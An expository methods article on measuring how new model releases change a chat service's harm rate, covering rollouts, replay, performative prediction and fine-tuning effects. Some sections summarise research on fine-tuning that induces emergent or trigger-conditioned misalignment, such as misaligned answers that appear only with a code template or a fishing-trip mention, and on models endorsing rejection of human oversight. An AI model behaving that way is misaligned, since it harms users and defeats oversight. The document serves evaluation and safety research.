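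The simulated person can also change along with the assistant. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two health coaches talking to a simulated 30-year-old man. If one coach uses technical language, the simulator may infer that the man is a serious athlete, while the other coach talks to someone less active. The comparison then contains a hidden composition effect, because the two coaches are talking to different kinds of people.

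Lin and colleagues suggest asking the simulated users about things that the assistant can't have changed, such as their race or background. If the answers differ between assistants, the simulated populations have drifted apart. Adding relevant details to the description of the user can reduce the drift, but less relevant ones sometimes make it worse.

Simulated users appear more reliable for ranking models than for measuring the size of an effect. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people each wrote an opening message, saw replies from four models and continued the conversation with all four. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment. The simulations recovered the overall ranking of the models, but they covered different topics and developed differently over several turns. The human experiment is a good way to study the effect through later prompts, because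 each person reacts to four different replies to the same message, though seeing them side by side may change how people respond to each.

Simulated users also tend to be too cooperative and to lack realistic frustration. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found both problems, which made the agents under test look more successful. Tests with such users would probably miss harms that begin with an angry or confused person. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users also exposed different failures from real ones, and worked least well as stand-ins for speakers of African American and Indian English.

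Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, but these weaknesses make that finding harder to interpret. The model's influence on later prompts may have little effect on the rates of the harms they tracked, or their simulated users may not have reacted as real users do.

### A randomized rollout with replay

Real users can provide the missing reactions once the developer is ready to release the model to some of them. Suppose that in the second period of the chat example, a random half of users keep the old model. They send 55% work, 37.5% personal advice and 7.5% role-play prompts, while users who get the new model send the mix given earlier of 50% work, 40% personal advice and 10% role-play. Because the assignment was random, any difference between the two mixes beyond chance is an effect of the model.

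The live service provides two harm rates, 58 per 100,000 for the old model and 70.5 for the new one. Replaying each group's prompts through the other model provides the other two:

| | Prompts from users with the old model | Prompts from users with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 58 | 69 |
| New model | 57.5 | 70.5 |

By itself, the randomized rollout identifies only the total effect, 70.5 − 58 = 12.5. It can't show whether the new model gives worse answers or attracts riskier questions. With replay, the developer can split the total into a response effect of 1.5 on the new group's prompts and an effect through prompts of 69 − 58 = 11. If the response effect is measured on the old group's prompts instead, it is −0.5 and the effect through prompts is 13.

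A group that keeps the old model measures R(old, new) directly only if the two models lead people to ask the same things. Here the group's rate is 58, while R(old, new) is 69.

The rollout also divides the composition effect of 27. The old model's rate rose from 42 to 58 among people who never used the new one, so 16 of the 27 came from outside changes. The new model caused the other 11. The whole change in the harm rate is now

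28.5 = 16 (outside changes) + 11 (new model's effect on prompts) + 1.5 (new model's responses)

If the developer went back to the old model, users would at first still ask the new mix of questions, so the harm rate would fall by only 1.5. If their habits then returned to those of the other group, the reduction would grow to 12.5. The developer can test this by switching a random subset of users back and tracking what they ask. Their habits could be slow to return, since those of individual Bing Copilot users changed little over several months.

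Users' first messages can show whether the model changes what people ask within a conversation or from one conversation to the next. If users don't know which model they have, both groups should open their conversations the same way on launch day. If their first messages start to differ over the following weeks, people have learned from earlier conversations. If only the messages later in a conversation differ, the cause is within that conversation.

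This design needs a lot of data when harm is rare. With 200,000 graded turns from each group, the total effect of 12.5 has a standard error of about 8. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 650,000 turns from each group, or more if a few users account for much of the harm.

A rollout also misses some of the new model's effects:

- People who join because of the launch may end up in either group, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal how much harm those newcomers add.
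- Users talk to each other. If someone with the new model posts a jailbreak and people with the old one copy it, the groups become more alike than they would have been in separate services.
- A rate per turn misses changes in how much people use the service. If the new model doubles the length of risky conversations without changing the share of harmful replies, the amount of harm doubles but the rate may not move.

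The developer can address the last problem by also reporting harmful outputs per assigned user. Releasing the model in some countries before others would contain more of the sharing between users, but would leave fewer independent units to compare.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a formal account of models that change their own data. Their standard example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and define its performative risk as

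PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)

If harm is the loss, the performative risk is the model's harm rate on the prompts it leads people to write, such as 70.5 for the new chat model. The decoupled performative risk is one model's loss on data that another model produces. R(old, new) is an example if the new model produced the new prompts.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals. A performatively optimal model has the lowest risk when each model is measured on the data it produces itself. A performatively stable model has the lowest risk of any model on the data the stable model produces, so retraining on those data would not replace it.

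In the chat example, the old model is optimal because its harm rate on its own users' prompts is 58, compared with 70.5 for the new model. But neither model is stable. While the old model is deployed, replay on current prompts shows that the new one would have a slightly lower rate, 57.5. After the switch, replay on the new users' prompts shows that the old one would have a lower rate, 69. A developer who always chose the model with the lower harm rate on recent prompts would keep switching between them.

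Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the loss is well behaved and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. They measure that response by a number ε such that

distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

The theorem requires the loss to be smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means it curves upward everywhere, like a bowl. The losses used to train language models don't have this shape, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that repeated rounds of safety training will converge.

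The same framework also covers attackers. Perdomo and colleagues treat people who adapt to a decision rule for their own advantage as a special case of it, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the idea to adversarial attacks.

The original framework assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. That fails in the chat example, where the old model's rate rose from 42 to 58 because of outside changes. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, therefore allow both kinds of shift:

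D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) · D(θ) + α_t · P_t

Here P_t is the part of the data at time t that would be the same whatever the developer deployed, and α_t is its share. The composition effect comes entirely from outside if α_t is 1 and entirely from the model if α_t is 0. Lee and Zrnic show that a large outside share helps retraining settle, because each new model changes less of the data. But if the outside part moves unpredictably, retraining on recent data keeps fitting the model to prompts that have already changed.

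A developer that trains its next model on logged conversations adds another feedback loop. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) points out that such a system influences which prompts and responses become its training data, and that errors in one round carry over into the next. If the new chat model attracts more role-play requests, its successor will learn from more role-play, including the conversations that went badly.

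## When can the response effect be credited to fine-tuning?

Two releases can differ in more than fine-tuning on logged conversations. If the serving environment (system prompt, filters, tools, routing or sampling settings) also changes, a replay that runs each model in its own environment measures the combined effect of all the changes. The response effect then describes the whole deployed system and can't be credited to fine-tuning alone.

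To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, the developer has to run the checkpoints saved just before and just after fine-tuning on the same inputs in the same environment, so that fine-tuning is the only difference between them. If the new release started from a different pretrained model than the old one, comparing the two releases also measures the effect of pretraining.

### Changing the weights and the system prompt separately

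Suppose the new model in the chat example is a fine-tuned version of the old one, and the developer rewrote the system prompt for the same release. On the new prompts, the old system had a harm rate of 69 per 100,000 turns and the new one has a rate of 70.5. Two more replays fill in the missing combinations (the numbers are invented):

| | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69 | 60 |
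| After fine-tuning | 85 | 70.5 |

The response effect is only 1.5 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns because the new system prompt removed almost as many as fine-tuning added. Fine-tuning added 16 under the old system prompt and 10.5 under the new one. The new system prompt removed 9 before fine-tuning and 14.5 after it. The interaction is 10.5 − 16 = −5.5, so the new system prompt prevents some of the harm that fine-tuning would otherwise have added.

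A developer who intends to keep the new system prompt should use the figure of 10.5, because reverting to the earlier checkpoint would prevent that much harm. Someone who saw only the 1.5 would probably keep the fine-tuned weights.

This is a factorial design, in which all four runs help to estimate each effect, so the averages are fairly precise. With 200,000 graded replies per combination, the average effect of fine-tuning is 13.25, with a standard error of about 6. The interaction has a standard error of about 12, so the developer couldn't distinguish it from zero.

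Testing every combination of six changed parts would take 64 runs. Starting from the new system and restoring one old part at a time takes only seven. The difference between the new system's result and each of the others shows what one part contributes while the rest stay new, although the six differences needn't add up to the whole response effect. The developer can test filters that only block finished replies without generating new ones, by applying the old and new versions to stored replies. Some combinations also make little sense. An old checkpoint may be unable to call a new tool, and its failures would then be weak evidence about fine-tuning.

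### A safety prompt that backfired

Real interactions can be much larger than the one in this example. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model on grade-school math problems, with and without Meta's recommended safety prompt, a system prompt that tells the model to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe. They sent each version 400 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of requests whose answers got the worst rating, averaged over three training runs for the fine-tuned versions.

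| | Tested without safety prompt | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 2.75% | 0.00% |
| Fine-tuned without safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| Fine-tuned with safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

Fine-tuning without the safety prompt raised the harmful share by 8.25 percentage points when the test also left the prompt out, but by only 1.08 points when the test included it. Fine-tuning with the safety prompt raised the harmful share more when the test included the prompt. Including the prompt in the test raised this fine-tuned model's harmful share by 11.25 points, although it had lowered the original model's.

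Lyu and colleagues suspected that a model that learns from its training data to follow harmful instructions will follow them more readily when tested in the same format. They advise leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it at deployment. Models used this way still solved 30.0% of the math problems, compared with 33.4% for models trained and tested without the safety prompt.

If a developer replaced the original model, which had no safety prompt, with the third version and the safety prompt, the harmful share would rise by 15.33 points. Fine-tuning accounts for a rise of 4.08 points if the weights change first, and 18.08 points if the system prompt changes first. In the second case, the safety prompt is credited with removing 2.75 points, even though adding it to the fine-tuned model raises the harmful share by 11.25 points.

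### What else has to stay fixed

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that even harmless training data can make a model less safe. After they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions and answers, the model's rate of harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt before and after fine-tuning. This mattered because the original GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harm rate of 1.8%, 4.5% or 5.5% on these instructions, depending on which of three system prompts it received. If they had tested the original model with the prompt that gave 1.8% and the fine-tuned model with the one that gave 5.5%, they would have credited fine-tuning with an extra 3.7 points.

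Training also adds random variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each fine-tuning run five times and changed only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model complied with anywhere from 73% to 82% of 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning on the standard datasets made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the direction of the effect was reliable. But one run per dataset wouldn't be enough to show that one dataset was five points worse than another.

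A before-and-after comparison also can't show whether the harm came from what the data taught or from updating the weights. Fraser and colleagues tested this by having the Llama model answer the training questions itself, then fine-tuning it on its own answers. It became much less harmful than when it trained on the human-written answers. On one of the two question sets, it was safer than the original model after one pass through the data but slightly worse after more passes. Most of the damage therefore came from the content or format of the human-written answers.

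The same question arises for emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning causes bad behavior on unrelated topics. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues looked for this effect in eight open-weight models, fine-tuning each separately on thirteen datasets. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehavior. For most of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones.

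On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time, the bad answers produced an average shift of 0.233 and the controls produced one of −0.023. This is good evidence that the answers caused the shift, rather than the topics or fine-tuning itself.

The exception was Ministral 3 14B, which shifted by 0.275 after training on *secure* code. Part of its shift after training on insecure code may therefore come from training on code of any kind. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so their margins of error don't include the variation between seeds that Fraser and colleagues measured.

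### Why fine-tuning has no single effect on harm

Let h_before(x) and h_after(x) be the chances of a harmful answer to prompt x from the two checkpoints in the same environment. The effect of fine-tuning on that prompt is h_after(x) − h_before(x), and its effect on the harm rate is

Σₓ p(x) · [h_after(x) − h_before(x)]

The developer has to choose the population p(x), and the result can be large for one choice and close to zero for another.

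Without the safety prompt, the share of harmful responses from Lyu and colleagues' math-trained model rose by 8.25 percentage points on their own set of 400 requests, but only from 0.19% to 0.26% on AdvBench, an older set of 520. They had built their set from four categories in which fine-tuned models often failed. Neither figure estimates how often a math tutor's ordinary users would receive harmful responses.

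The format can matter as much as the request. Another of their models was fine-tuned on the math problems in a plain-text format, without the markers that normally separate a user's message from the reply. Fine-tuning raised its share of harmful responses to the 400 requests by 41 points when the test used the same plain format, and by 0.08 points when the test used the usual chat format with the safety prompt.

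Two tests of emergent misalignment can also give very different results for the same model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Its honesty score on MASK, which tests whether a model will lie under pressure, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

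Some fine-tuned models look safe until a prompt resembles their training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. They then asked the models the eight questions researchers commonly use to test for emergent misalignment, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned. The figure was 25% when a system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python code template.

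They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. As with other triggers, ordinary traffic may contain too few such prompts to reveal the problem.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model again gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With a preamble about preparing class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same preamble, so the preamble alone didn't cause the misalignment.

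A test that scores only coherent answers can also end up comparing different sets of answers before and after fine-tuning. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, found misaligned answers after training on unusual but harmless aesthetic preferences. Their reported rate of 5.88% is 54 of the 918 answers that their grader considered coherent. Out of all 1,200 answers, the rate is 4.5%. If fine-tuning makes a model ramble on some prompts, those answers are left out, and the rate after fine-tuning covers a different set of answers from the rate before. Domingues and colleagues checked for this by recalculating their results on only the items they could score both times, and they found the same pattern of shifts.

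Describing the training only by its content, as in "fine-tuned on bad medical advice", leaves out part of the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the training prompts, with the same content, greatly affected how much misalignment emerged.

### One result, two populations

Domingues and colleagues published enough detail to calculate how the same fine-tuning would affect different services. The table uses their results for Google's Gemma 4 31B, averaged over the thirteen datasets. The last two columns give invented mixes of prompts for a homework helper and an app for talking to fictional characters.

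| Kind of prompt | Misbehavior before | Change, in points | Homework helper | Character app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 22.7% | +0.1 | 70% | 10% |
| Users pressing an opinion or a wrong answer | 5.8% | +1.1 | 25% | 10% |
| Pressure to deny a fact | 70.3% | +12.3 | 5% | 50% |
| Invitations to reject human oversight of AI | 0.0% | +6.6 | 0% | 20% |
| Requests for insults or hate | 5.4% | +4.3 | 0% | 10% |

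For the homework helper, fine-tuning raises the rate by

(0.70 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 1.1) + (0.05 × 12.3) ≈ 1.0 point

from 20.9% to 21.8%. The same sum for the character app gives 8.0 points, from 38.5% to 46.6%. The effect is about eight times as large, although the weights are identical. A simple average over all eight kinds of misbehavior in the study would be 3.6 points, which describes neither service.

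Prompts that press the homework helper to deny a fact make up only 5% of its prompts but produce nearly two-thirds of its increase. If their share were 10%, with fewer factual questions, the effect would be 1.6 points instead of 1.0.

These rates are far higher than a live service would have, because the test items try to provoke misbehavior. The calculation assumes that real prompts of each kind are as provocative as the test items. The calculation shows how much the result depends on the mix of prompts, but the 1.0 and 8.0 aren't forecasts.

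The direction of the effect can also depend on the mix of prompts. Averaged over the models, the controls trained on good answers became slightly worse on factual questions and better at resisting pressure to lie. Combining the published shifts with the models' average starting rates gives changes in the harm rate of roughly +2 and −5 points. If these were the only two kinds of prompt, this harmless fine-tuning would raise the overall harm rate when less than about 28% of prompts involved pressure to lie, and lower it when more did. The study gives no margins of error for these two shifts, so the threshold is approximate.

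### Training on what users recently asked

Developers often choose fine-tuning data based on what users have started to ask. The prompts and the model's responses then change together over time, even if neither directly affects the other within a single week.

In the chat example, suppose the developer notices that role-play is growing and fine-tunes the old model on recent role-play conversations. This lowers the harm rate for role-play from 400 to 300 per 100,000 turns and leaves the other rates unchanged. Meanwhile, role-play doubles from 5% to 10% of traffic, and the rest of the mix shifts as before. The overall rate rises from 42 to 59. The shift in prompts added 27, and fine-tuning removed 10.

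If this happens at every release, a chart of the service's history will show more harm after each round of role-play training. An analyst could easily conclude that the training causes harm, just as someone could conclude that medicine causes illness because sicker people take more of it. Adding more releases to the chart won't correct this mistake, because the developer trains on role-play when role-play is growing. Running both checkpoints on the same prompts shows the reduction of 10 directly.

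The measured benefit also depends on which prompts are used. On the old prompts, the same training removes only 5 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns, because role-play was half as common. When fine-tuning targets growing uses, a test on older traffic is therefore likely to understate its benefit.

Testing on the training conversations can overstate the effect of fine-tuning. Suppose half of the replayed role-play prompts were in the fine-tuning data, and the model's harm rate is 100 on those and 300 on new ones. The measured rate for role-play would be 200, and fine-tuning would appear to remove 20 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns instead of 10. The developer can prevent this by excluding some users from the training data and testing only on their conversations.

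Even a clean test on the right prompts doesn't show whether it helped that the training conversations were recent. To find out, the developer could fine-tune a second copy of the same checkpoint on an equal number of older role-play conversations and compare the two copies on the new prompts.

### Why a variance share can't answer the question

In *SHARP*, the study of social harms, prompts accounted for 25.8% of the variance and models for 13.9%, but these shares describe a fixed test, not a change between two releases. The study gave the same 901 prompts to eleven models and fitted the equation

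score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + remainder

A higher score means more harm. Replacing Llama 3.1 405B with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on these prompts lowers the average score from 2.15 to 0.16. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Gemini 1.5 Pro raises it only from 0.45 to 0.46. The prompts stay the same in each replacement, so the composition effect is zero and the whole change is a response effect. The variance shares are the same in both cases, although the response effect is large in the first and negligible in the second.

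A large prompt share doesn't imply a large composition effect either. If a service's users replaced every question with an equally risky one, the harm rate would stay the same even if risk varied widely from prompt to prompt. The shares also depend on which prompts and models the researchers included. Choosing more similar models would lower the model share without changing how any model behaves.

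The remaining 60.3% of the variance is the part most relevant to fine-tuning. The equation assumes that switching models changes the score by the same amount on every prompt. Fine-tuning that causes harm only on prompts about fishing trips breaks this assumption, and most of its effect would end up in the remainder, mixed with the randomness of sampled answers. *SHARP* took one answer from each model to each prompt, but separating the effect from the randomness would take several.
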